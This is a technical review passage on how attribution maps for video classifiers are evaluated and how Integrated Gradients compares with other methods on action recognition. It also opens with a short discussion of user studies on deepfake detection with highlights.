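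For video classifiers, *TraCE* (2026) compared explanations based on movement paths with other methods in a study of 50 people. The study examined whether the explanations conveyed motion and helped people understand a prediction. A viewer could feel they understand a prediction without being able to tell that it is wrong, as the bird experiment shows.

### Highlights and fake footage

People are not very good at spotting fake video unaided. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two deepfake datasets. On one dataset, they were right 63.3% of the time. This rose to 68.0% after corrective feedback and a second viewing of the same videos, but participants may have remembered particular clips instead of learning to recognise fakes in general.

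Detectors often help people by giving them a number. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people rated a video, saw a detector's estimate of the probability that it was fake, and could then revise their rating. The experiment used 54 videos, half of them deepfakes, and the detector classified 78% of them correctly. Because people may revise their ratings after seeing a detector's prediction alone, a trial of highlights needs a group that sees the prediction without highlights. Otherwise, researchers could credit the highlights with an improvement that came from the prediction.

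It is easier to measure which explanations people prefer than whether explanations help them. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), which covers still images, raters preferred detailed written explanations of deepfake verdicts to human-written ones in 61.8% of comparisons, and preferred the human-written ones in 30.0%. These ratings don't show whether either kind helped anyone identify a fake.

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), a competition built on the same data, still leaves to future work the question of whether explanations help users verify a model's predictions and act on them. For video, a trial could build on *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026). Viewers in that study judged 20 five-second clips, half of them AI-generated, and named the visual elements that made them suspect a fake. In the new trial, one group could see only the clip, a second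 could also see the detector's verdict, and two more could see the clip and verdict with either a real highlight or a control map. The clips should include genuine footage that the detector wrongly flags, because a persuasive highlight could do the most harm there.

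## How a highlight is tested against the classifier

A trial with people can show whether a highlight is useful, but not whether it marks what the classifier relied on. Checking this directly would require the true contribution of each pixel, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues call such a reference map "hardly obtainable". Many scores don't even have a single correct set of contributions. For the product $x_1x_2$ from the second section, for example, IG assigns half the score to each frame, although blacking out either one removes all of it. Running the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden regions is impractical, because a clip of 392 tokens has $2^{392}$, or about $10^{118}$, combinations.

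Every test of a highlight is indirect. Some tests alter regions of the clip in the order the attribution map ranks them and record the classifier's score for the target class, which measures faithfulness. Others compare the map with boxes or time intervals that people have marked, which measures plausibility.

### Insertion and deletion

The insertion test rebuilds a clip from nothing.

1. Divide the clip into regions and rank them by their attributions.
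2. Start from a clip without information, such as one filled with the average of the training data.
3. Restore the highest-ranked regions, run the classifier and record the target score.
4. Repeat step 3 with the next regions until the clip is complete, then average the recorded scores.

The average approximates the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the score against the share of the clip restored. For $N$ clips and $L$ steps, it is

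$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L} F\big(\tilde{x}^{(n,l)}\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(n,l)}$ is clip $n$ after step $l$. A higher value is better. The deletion test starts from the complete clip and removes the highest-ranked regions first, so a lower value is better.

Suppose a clip has four regions and the empty clip scores 0. Inserting the regions in the map's order gives scores of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.80. Inserting them in a random order, which in this example happens to be the reverse of the map's order, gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.475. The deletion scores follow from the same numbers. Deleting in the map's order gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.225. Deleting in the reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.55.

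Some papers subtract the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC, which here gives 0.575 for the map and −0.075 for the reversed order. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026), a study of attribution for VideoMamba, computes this difference in three ways: by ranking whole frames, which tests only timing; by ranking patches within each frame, which tests only position; and by ranking all patches of the clip together.

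Step size limits what a curve can show. Trędowicz and colleagues change a sixteenth of the clip at a time. In a 16-frame clip, that is as many pixels as one full frame, so a small ball could vanish from all 16 frames in the first step. The curve then wouldn't show whether the map ranked the ball first or only near the top. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which deals with very large images, uses logarithmic steps because the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of such an image.

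### Clips the network never saw

Deletion creates clips unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is strange rather than because evidence was lost. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) credits this objection to Hooker and colleagues.

Li and colleagues ran into the problem on video. Different versions of the insertion and deletion tests ranked the same attribution methods differently, and in some versions random maps beat maps from established methods. They therefore devised a reliability check for the tests themselves, based on two assumptions:

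- On any single clip, a map computed according to a reasonable theory is more faithful than a random map.
- Attribution methods keep the same order of faithfulness from clip to clip.

For each clip $p$, let $w_p$ be the share of methods whose maps beat the random map. Let $\rho_{pq}$ be the Spearman rank correlation between the methods' results on clips $p$ and $q$, which is 1 if the methods come out in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The reliability of a test is

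$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}.$$

For example, suppose all the methods beat the random map on clips 1 and 2, but only a fifth of them do on clip 3. The correlation is 0.9 between clips 1 and 2, 0.1 between clips 1 and 3, and 0 between clips 2 and 3. Their unweighted average is 0.33, but $\alpha$ is 0.66 because clip 3 has little weight.

Li and colleagues applied the check to random maps and five methods: plain gradients, IG, Grad-CAM and two versions of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the clip. They changed the clips in 7-by-7-pixel patches or in about 256 superpixels per frame, and deletion was much less reliable than insertion in both cases.

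In tests by Li and colleagues, deletion ranked random maps above Grad-CAM, because the average score fell faster when regions were removed in random order. In one example, they removed 20% of the pixels according to each map. The randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise, but the network gave it the lower probability. They concluded that many small, scattered holes disrupt the network even when they miss the important parts. Removing superpixels, which leaves larger connected holes, made deletion slightly more reliable. Li and colleagues then dropped deletion and reported only insertion.

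The result for random maps is stronger evidence against deletion than $\alpha$ is. If $w_p$ is the same for every clip, the weights cancel. A test could rank random maps above four of the five methods on every clip and still have $\alpha = 1$, as long as it always ranked the methods in the same order. A constant bias can also raise $\alpha$. Li and colleagues suggest that smooth maps do well on insertion because connected regions trigger the network's response sooner. If so, insertion could favour smooth maps on every clip, which would make it look reliable.

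Picard and colleagues give another reason for caution about insertion. On photographs, changing the fill, the content that replaces missing regions, affected insertion rankings much less than deletion rankings. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were highly unusual for the network, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. They think insertion rankings are stable because every test begins with a strange image, and the maps that make it familiar to the network in the fewest steps score best. Using insertion alone therefore doesn't avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

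### The fill can choose the winner

The choice of fill can change which method does better in a deletion test. Suppose the score is $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (0.2, 0.9). With a black baseline, IG gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$, so it ranks $x_2$ first. A plain gradient map ranks $x_1$ first, because its gradient is 3 and that of $x_2$ is 1. If the test replaces a value with 0, $F$ drops by 0.9 for $x_2$ and 0.6 for $x_1$, which favors IG's ranking. If the test instead darkens a value by 0.1, $F$ drops by 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, which favors the gradient map's ranking.

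Picard and colleagues derive a general version of this result for linear models. When the fill is zeros, IG, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE give the best possible deletion score. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the best score when the test adds uniform noise to the pixels. The deletion ranking also depended heavily on the fill in a test of more than 15 attribution methods on a real image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs.

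IG can score worse in a test that fills missing regions with values different from its baseline. Li and colleagues used a black baseline for IG but filled missing regions with the training average. A pixel that already has the average value can get a high attribution relative to black, even though restoring it changes nothing in the test. Papers should therefore state exactly which fill they use. Trędowicz and colleagues describe theirs as the dataset mean in the main text but as the clip mean in the appendix. The clip mean may preserve the overall colour of a scene, such as the green of a football pitch.

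One remedy is to repeat the test with several fills and report whether the ranking holds. Another is to check the fill itself. An image made entirely of fill should give all classes about the same score, but Picard and colleagues found that their network confidently predicted a class for most fills. None of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the images close to normal. They propose a fill tailored to the network, an image optimised so that the features just before the final layer are zero. On photographs, this fill improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the images close to normal.

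Even when the removed region is filled well, its outline can remain visible. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content. For example, a racket-shaped grey hole still gives the network the outline of a racket.

ROAD (remove and debias) replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, to help the hole blend into its surroundings, and then runs the original network. Large holes still become smooth patches, which real footage may not contain. On video, a fill that also uses neighbouring frames could restore a ball that the test removed from only one frame.

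Networks that process tokens can be tested without a fill by leaving the removed tokens out of the sequence. Trędowicz and colleagues repeated their tests this way, although the network then receives a shorter sequence than in training. The two procedures can give different results. One adjustment to their attribution method reduced a penalty on regions where the network's layers gave conflicting evidence. For patches within frames of Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, the adjustment improved the result by 2.7 standardised units with a fill and worsened it by 6.6 without one.

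### Retraining the network

In ROAR (remove and retrain), the tester computes maps for all training and test clips, removes the top-ranked pixels from each clip, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training clips. The altered test clips therefore resemble those the network was trained on. A large fall in test accuracy counts in the maps' favour. KAR (keep and retrain) retains only the top-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy is better.

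Li and colleagues used KAR on a dataset of 3,207 videos and kept 5%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, so each attribution method needed six newly trained networks. Computing one IG map per video, with 50 steps per map, would also take about 160,000 forward and backward passes.

Retraining deals with the unfamiliar inputs but tests a different network. Suppose every tennis clip shows both a racket and a court, and the original classifier uses only the racket. A faithful map marks the racket. After ROAR removes the racket, the new network can learn to use the court, so accuracy barely falls and the map wrongly appears unfaithful. KAR can instead pass a map that wrongly marks the court, because the new network can learn from the court alone. With either method, the new network may also learn to recognise a class by the shape of the removed regions.

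Retraining tests are better for finding which pixels contain information about a label. A developer might use them to look for shortcuts in a dataset, but they are weak evidence about why an existing detector flagged a particular clip.

### Boxes and labelled steps

The pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map falls inside a box that a person drew. Li and colleagues also count a hit if the point is within 7 pixels of the box. In a frame of 112 by 112 pixels, this tolerance raises a random point's chance of hitting a 30-by-30 box from about 7% to about 15%, if the box is well away from the edges.

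The test doesn't alter the clip, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. However, it measures plausibility, which is how well the map matches human expectations. In one of the datasets Li and colleagues used, the boxes surround the people performing the actions, so a map that correctly marks the basketball backboard counts as a miss.

Boxes are more informative when the label depends on what is inside them. The Something-Something dataset labels clips by how people handle objects, as in "Putting something onto something", and the boxes mark hands and objects. Even there, the network may rely on a shortcut outside the boxes.

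The pointing game is too easy when the boxes are large, because a random point will often land inside one. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs, where the boxes covered 59% of the image on average. A random point scored about 0.61. On one standard network, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92.

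Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total that fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on three networks but scored only 0.51 to 0.60 here, and most of its lead over the other methods disappeared. They took the absolute value of every attribution first, so a pixel that counted strongly against the label could be a map's highest point. The test should treat signs the same way as the highlight that viewers will see.

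For timing, Trędowicz and colleagues used COIN, a collection of instructional videos in which people marked the start and end of each step. They report three measures:

- the share of clips in which the most important frame falls inside the marked step;
- the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the step;
- the temporal overlap, which divides the number of frames in both the step and the map's top 25% by the number in either.

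If a step covers 12 of 32 frames, and 6 of the map's top 8 frames fall inside it, the overlap is 6/(12 + 8 − 6) = 0.43. If all 8 fell inside it, the overlap would be 8/12 = 0.67, the highest possible value, because the step is longer than the selection. An overlap below 1 may therefore reflect the length of the step rather than an error in the map.

These measures also test plausibility. A classifier might recognise "Open a champagne bottle" from the bottle standing on a table before anyone touches it. To test the timeline against the classifier instead, Trędowicz and colleagues masked all but the highest-ranked frames and measured accuracy. They compared the result with accuracy on evenly spaced frames. On COIN, accuracy could be higher with some frames masked than on the full clip, apparently because some low-ranked frames had misled the classifier. Accuracy is therefore also an imperfect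 measure of reliance, since a misleading frame can have a strong influence.

### Control maps and confidence intervals

A score means little unless it is compared with the scores of maps made without the classifier. On 300 Something-Something clips, a fixed blob in the centre of the frame scored 0.70 on the pointing game, the same as IG on one VideoMamba network. Random maps scored 0.44. IG beat the random maps but only matched the blob, which scored well because the marked objects tend to be near the centre.

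The centre map also does well on some faithfulness tests. For patches within frames of the same dataset, its gap between insertion and deletion was 0.101, compared with −0.031 for random maps. This may be because the classifier's evidence is often near the centre, or because connected regions do better than scattered ones. A smooth map should therefore have to outperform a smooth control as well as random noise.

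The random score of −0.031 also shows that zero isn't always the break-even point. The insertion clips contained slightly less of the footage (1/16 to 14/16) than the deletion clips (2/16 to 15/16), which probably pushed the random maps' score below zero.

Controls can expose errors in the software too. A uniform map has the same value everywhere, so every pixel ties for the highest value. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes that such a map would score a perfect 1.000 on the pointing game if any tied pixel inside the box counted as a hit, and breaks ties at random instead. A similar problem may explain why the centre map's peak fell inside the labelled COIN step in only 7.3% of clips, compared with roughly 50% for random maps. If the blob is identical in every frame, all frames tie, and software that picks the first frame will usually miss the step.

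Attribution methods can also be tested on clips where no frame should matter more than another. Trędowicz and colleagues used 40 clips of pure noise. With MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, importance still declined from the first frame to the last on Something-Something. The correlation between a frame's score and its position was −0.72, compared with 0.04 for random maps. A peak at the start of a MambaLRP timeline may therefore come from the order in which the network scans the frames.

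Confidence intervals show whether a difference could be due to the choice of clips. In the COIN test, the random control's peak fell inside the step in 44.3% to 52.0% of 300 clips across three network sizes. Since the control doesn't use the network, the 7.7-point range is noise. A method that scores 5 points higher than another on a test of this size may therefore not be better.

A confidence interval around a pointing score should treat the clip as the unit, because neighbouring frames resemble one another. The 300 Something-Something clips have 4,645 frames with boxes. If the frames were all independent, the 95% interval around a score of 0.70 would be about ±1.3 percentage points. If each clip counts only once, it is about ±5 points. Resampling whole clips gives an interval without assuming either extreme. When two methods explain the same clips, an interval for the difference within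 each clip is more informative than two separate intervals.

### Do the tests agree?

The insertion and deletion tests can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose regions A and B contain the evidence, C and D are irrelevant, and the classifier's score is either 0 or 1. A good map ranks the regions A, B, C, D. A poor one misses B and ranks them A, C, D, B.

| Classifier | Map | Insertion mean (higher is better) | Deletion mean (lower is better) |
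|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A or B | Good | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Needs A or B | Poor | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Needs A and B | Good | 0.75 | 0 |
| Needs A and B | Poor | 0.25 | 0 |

Only deletion reveals that the poor map missed B when either region is enough, and only insertion reveals it when both are necessary. Using insertion alone, as Li and colleagues did, can therefore fail to reveal that a map missed evidence when a clip contains several clues that are each sufficient.

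Recent studies find that insertion and deletion disagree in practice. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, tested maps for networks that label the regions of a photograph. Insertion tended to favour broad maps, and the method that ranked first on insertion did not rank first on deletion. They relied mainly on deletion and used insertion as a supplement, the opposite of what Li and colleagues did for video. Sakib and colleagues report variation between runs but no formal significance tests.

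The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually produce different rankings. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can beat leading methods on existing measures. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and they recommend using several tests and reporting where the results differ.

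Some tests fail to distinguish between the methods. Faithfulness correlation measures whether hiding a random set of pixels changes the score more when the set has higher attributions. In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, the average correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference between methods (p = 0.57). For each image, they hid 20 sets of only 224 positions, each less than half a percent of the image. Larger sets or more repetitions might give a clearer result.

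A method tuned to one test also needs to be checked with a different one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps for the insertion and deletion curves, and also examines its best methods with the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest change that makes the classifier predict another class.

High faithfulness scores don't guarantee that a map will help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and µFidelity (a correlation test that hides random patches) all poorly predicted how useful maps were in practice.

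Results from one classifier may not apply to another. When Nishankar and colleagues ranked attribution methods by the pointing game on eight networks, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

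## How the method has performed on action recognition

On video classifiers, Integrated Gradients has identified useful evidence much better than random maps, but other methods have usually done better. Li and colleagues found this in 2021 on a convolutional and a recurrent network, and Trędowicz and colleagues found it again in 2026 on VideoMamba, a state-space model. The size of the gap varied with the network, the dataset and the test.

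### The 2021 comparison

Li and colleagues trained two models, R(2+1)D and an LSTM that takes frame features from an image network, on three datasets. UCF101-24 contains 24 human actions, EPIC-Object contains 20 kinds of object in kitchen footage filmed from the cook's viewpoint, and their subset of Something-Something V2 has 25 labels for ways of handling things. R(2+1)D classified 97% of the UCF101-24 test clips correctly but only 66% of the Something-Something clips. The LSTM's accuracy was 89% and 42%, respectively.

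The IG maps were computed with 50 steps and a black baseline, using the probability of the correct class as the target score. The table gives insertion scores for square patches, where higher is better. The last column gives the percentage of R(2+1)D maps on UCF101-24 whose highest point fell in or near the box around the person.

| Method | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, LSTM | EPIC-Object, R(2+1)D | Something-Something, R(2+1)D | Pointing game (%) |
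|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 15.7 |
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 31.8 |
| Blur IG | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 39.3 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 40.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 42.3 |
| XRAI | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 48.3 |
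| STEP | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 56.1 |

On UCF101-24, gradient times input had an insertion score of 0.53, while IG, which averages the gradient over 50 clips along a path, scored 0.70. This difference is the best evidence here for averaging along a path. Saturation is a likely reason for it, because R(2+1)D was nearly always right on this dataset and the target was a softmax probability.

Blur IG scored below ordinary IG on every dataset and with both networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* had found the opposite on photographs, so a path that works well for still images may not work well for video.

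The LSTM's results are closer together. On Something-Something, every method scored between 0.20 and 0.25, compared with 0.12 for random maps. Li and colleagues suggest that this type of network responds less to changes in its input than a 3D convolutional network does. The test therefore separates good maps from mediocre ones less clearly.

The pointing game was almost useless on EPIC-Object. IG scored 7.1% on R(2+1)D, and the best method scored 9.4%. The objects are small, the camera moves quickly, and annotators marked only two frames per second, so many boxes don't fit their objects.

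### STEP and the advantage of smooth maps

STEP (Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbations) is the method that Li and colleagues proposed. Instead of using gradients to score each pixel, it searches for a mask that keeps a fixed share $v$ of the clip and gives the target class the highest possible probability when the rest is blurred:

$$M_v = \underset{\text{area}(M)=v}{\arg\max}\; F\big(M \odot x + (1-M)\odot \text{blur}(x)\big).$$

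Here $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. STEP runs this search for shares of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, adds the four masks and smooths the sum.

Without further constraints, the search can keep large areas in some frames and almost nothing in others. STEP therefore adds a term that favours masks built from small ellipsoids, which join into tubes that follow an object over time. On UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, ellipsoids eight frames long raised the insertion score from 0.761 to 0.805.

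STEP leads on the insertion test partly because it searches for a small region that produces a high probability by itself, which is almost what the test measures. In a more independent retraining test, networks trained on only the 5% or 10% of pixels that STEP ranked highest were clearly more accurate than networks trained on the pixels chosen by other methods.

Li and colleagues suspected that smooth maps score higher on the insertion test, and their results support this. XRAI, which averages IG attributions over regions, scored 0.50 on Something-Something, while IG scored 0.31. The averaging may have removed noise, but it may also have produced shapes that score well on the test.

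The lead of Grad-CAM and XRAI over IG also depended on whether the test inserted square patches or superpixels. With superpixels of about the same size as the patches, all three methods scored 0.68 on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D. On Something-Something, Grad-CAM's lead over IG fell from 0.23 to 0.13, and XRAI's fell from 0.19 to 0.08.

Grad-CAM's success on Something-Something is surprising because the labels depend on movement, while its maps have only two time steps for a 16-frame clip. Li and colleagues propose that R(2+1)D relies on regions that persist through the clip, not on isolated regions in particular frames. They used only random maps as a control. A smooth map made without the classifier, such as a central blob, would have helped to show whether Grad-CAM did well for this reason or because smooth maps score better on the test.

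STEP's search also takes a lot of computation, and Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, add that noise can make its maps unclear. They instead move a rectangular mask along with an object, using optical flow, and measure how far the score falls. To avoid running the network once per mask, they estimate the fall from a single gradient:

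$$\text{fall in score} \approx \sum_{i \in \text{hidden}} \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - v_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the value that replaces pixel value $x_i$. The right-hand side is the same as a one-step IG calculation with the fill as its baseline, added up over the hidden region. It is fast, but it can miss evidence once the score has saturated, which is the problem that IG's extra steps address.

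### The 2026 comparison on VideoMamba

Trędowicz and colleagues tested IG on three sizes of VideoMamba with Something-Something V2, Kinetics-400 and COIN. They used 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, and didn't report how close the attributions came to completeness. More steps might have improved IG's results. For COIN, they used only 706 test videos because most of the dataset's YouTube links no longer work, so their COIN results aren't comparable with results on the full test set.

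Their own method, READ, uses the structure of a state-space model. The classifier reads VideoMamba's hidden state at the end of the backward scan. Expanding the update rule gives that final state as a sum:

$$h_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \big(A_T A_{T-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\big)\,B_s x_s .$$

Each term is what position $s$ added to the state, after all the later steps have reduced it. READ calculates these terms in one forward pass and estimates how much each one raised or lowered the target logit. The sum is exact within each block of layers, but READ only approximates how later blocks process the result.

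READ also borrows the idea of averaging gradients along a path. VideoMamba normalises its final vector before classifying it, so a contribution that only makes the vector longer doesn't affect the logit. READ averages the gradient of this step over the change that each block makes. On Kinetics-400, this raised the faithfulness of patch rankings within frames to 0.433, from 0.420 when the gradient was taken only at the end.

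The next table shows the gap between the insertion and deletion scores for the small version of VideoMamba. Layer-CAM is related to Grad-CAM, and MambaLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to this kind of network.

| What the test ranks | Dataset | Random | Layer-CAM | IG | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | Something-Something | −0.025 | 0.095 | 0.081 | 0.184 | 0.154 |
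| Whole frames | Kinetics-400 | −0.024 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| Whole frames | COIN | −0.018 | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| Patches within frames | Something-Something | −0.031 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| Patches within frames | Kinetics-400 | −0.029 | 0.241 | 0.236 | 0.536 | 0.433 |
| Patches within frames | COIN | −0.032 | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.467 |
| All patches together | Something-Something | −0.031 | 0.302 | 0.217 | 0.474 | 0.390 |
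| All patches together | Kinetics-400 | −0.029 | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.547 | 0.452 |
| All patches together | COIN | −0.032 | 0.243 | 0.265 | 0.610 | 0.547 |

IG beat random maps and the central blob in all nine rows, but trailed MambaLRP and READ in all of them. When the test ranked all patches together, MambaLRP scored more than twice as high as IG on every dataset. For patches within frames, IG's smallest lead over the central blob was 0.104, on Something-Something.

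On Something-Something, IG and READ had similar insertion scores for patches within frames, but removing READ's top patches lowered the class probability more than removing IG's. IG may have found enough evidence to identify the action while missing other evidence for the label.

IG's maps are also more scattered than those of MambaLRP and READ. Half of IG's total absolute attribution was in 10.8% to 12.2% of the patches, compared with 6.6% to 8.6% for MambaLRP and 1.9% to 2.8% for READ. About half of IG's top-ranked patches had a top-ranked neighbour, compared with at least 81% for the other two methods. This scatter explains why viewers find raw IG overlays hard to read, though it doesn't make the maps wrong.

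IG did best on two tests of whether the maps depend on the network and the class. After Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all the learned weights with random ones, the IG maps had a correlation of 0.01 with the originals. The correlation between maps for the predicted class and the second most likely class was 0.32, compared with 0.70 for MambaLRP. Noise could contribute to both results, since two noisy maps will correlate weakly even if they reflect the same evidence.

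### Useful frames outside the labelled step

On COIN, IG ranked frames much better than chance when measured by the classifier's score, but no better than chance when measured against human labels. The labelled step contained 50.0% to 50.2% of IG's positive attribution, depending on the network's size. For random maps, the share was 50.0% to 50.1%, because the steps covered about half of the sampled frames.

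Both results can be true because the classifier can use frames outside the labelled step. Suppose a clip of someone opening a champagne bottle has four frames, the bottle is recognisable in frames 1 and 3, and the labelled step covers frames 3 and 4. If the classifier uses only the bottle, a faithful map splits the attribution equally between frames 1 and 3. Inserting those two frames restores the score immediately, but only half of the attribution falls inside the step, the same share as in a uniform map.

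Differences between the tests add to the discrepancy. The faithfulness test uses only the order of the frames, while the share of attribution also depends on the size of each score. A map could rank the frames well but give them such similar scores that the share stays near 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap between the step and IG's top quarter of frames depends only on order and was also close to chance (0.175 to 0.181, compared with 0.173 to 0.181 for random maps).

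IG probably also missed some evidence inside the labelled steps. The two methods with higher faithfulness on COIN put more of their positive attribution there than IG did, 55% to 57% for MambaLRP and 60% to 61% for READ. If their maps are closer to what the classifier used, the classifier's evidence was somewhat concentrated in those steps, and IG didn't show this.

### A preference for the first frame

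VideoMamba's backward scan processes the first frame last, just before the classifier uses the state. Information from that frame has had the least time to fade, so attribution methods may give it a high score regardless of its content. The table shows the percentage of 300 clips in which IG gave the first frame the highest score.

| Dataset | Expected by chance | Tiny network | Small network | Medium network |
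|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 6.2 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Kinetics-400 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| COIN | 3.1 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 11.7 |

All nine percentages are more than two standard errors above chance. The bias is weaker than Layer-CAM's, which reached 89.3% for the small network on Something-Something. READ was near chance on Something-Something and COIN, but on Kinetics-400 with the small network it favoured the first frame in 28.0% of clips, nearly twice as often as IG.

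Some of these peaks may be correct, because the first frame can contain real evidence and the network may rely on it more than on other frames. The pure-noise test described in the previous section could separate the effect of a frame's position from that of its content, but Trędowicz and colleagues don't report it for IG. Until someone runs that test, a peak at the start of an IG timeline on VideoMamba needs a check, such as replacing the first frame and measuring the change in the score.

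### Running cost

On one RTX 4090 graphics card, an IG map for the medium VideoMamba took 2,017 milliseconds and 5.47 GB of memory beyond an ordinary classification. An optimised version of MambaLRP took 143 milliseconds and 7.01 GB. READ took 125 milliseconds and 3.47 GB, or 172 milliseconds and 0.06 GB when it processed the network block by block.

The text of the READ paper says IG takes 0.99 seconds on the medium network, about half the time given in the paper's table. The text probably names the wrong network, because its figures for IG, READ and Layer-CAM all match the table's figures for the small network, where IG's total is 994 milliseconds. The table is therefore the better source.

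Integrated Gradients (IG) took 2,017 milliseconds for 16 steps, or about 126 milliseconds per step. At that rate, a 50-step map would take about 6.3 seconds, and making one for each of the 18 complete clips in ten seconds of footage would take nearly two minutes. IG needed close to the 5.67 GB of memory that Layer-CAM used, although Layer-CAM runs only one backward pass. This would be expected if the IG steps ran one after another. Running several steps at once would save time but use more memory.

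IG is faster than many perturbation methods. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which used photographs, an IG map took 480 milliseconds on average, compared with 32 for a plain gradient, 670 for RISE, 1,488 for LIME and 11,011 for occlusion.

### Do the rankings carry over to transformers?

Nishankar and colleagues tested one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids. The methods' rankings correlated only weakly between networks, averaging 0.35, as reported in the previous section. The correlation between the convolutional network and the larger of two EfficientViT networks was 0.17. The table gives pointing-game scores for three of the methods; a random point would score about 0.61 on average.

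| Network | Design | IG | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention over a reduced grid | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | Local and grid attention | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
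| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

IG scored close to chance on four of the transformers but did well on the other three. Grad-CAM showed nearly the opposite pattern. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information more evenly over the final layer. They say this makes Grad-CAM peak sharply in the wrong place.

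IG's low scores have at least two possible explanations. The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest attribution, so one stray value can turn a hit into a miss, and SmoothGrad's better results suggest that noise matters. These networks may also rely more on pixels outside the object. The networks differ in size as well as design, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design.

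*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) compares frame rankings for video transformers. The test adds frames in ranked order and averages the probability of the predicted class. The comparison includes STAA (Wang and Liu, 2025), a method for video transformers that takes its scores from attention weights and needs only one forward pass. Wijayasingha averaged these weights to get one score per frame.

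| Network and dataset | Random | IG | Grad-CAM | STAA | Wijayasingha's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18 (convolutional), UCF101 | 0.657 | 0.709 | 0.737 | – | 0.764 |
| R3D-18 (convolutional), UCF101 | 0.556 | 0.597 | 0.543 | – | 0.699 |
| V-JEPA 2 (transformer), Something-Something | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.511 | 0.468 | 0.783 |
| TimeSformer (transformer), Something-Something | 0.460 | 0.477 | 0.410 | 0.385 | 0.657 |

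IG beat a random order on all four networks, but by less than 0.02 on the transformers. The transformers were also tested on a different dataset, so either the dataset or the type of network could explain the smaller margin. STAA's scores are consistent with the earlier warning that a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the output.

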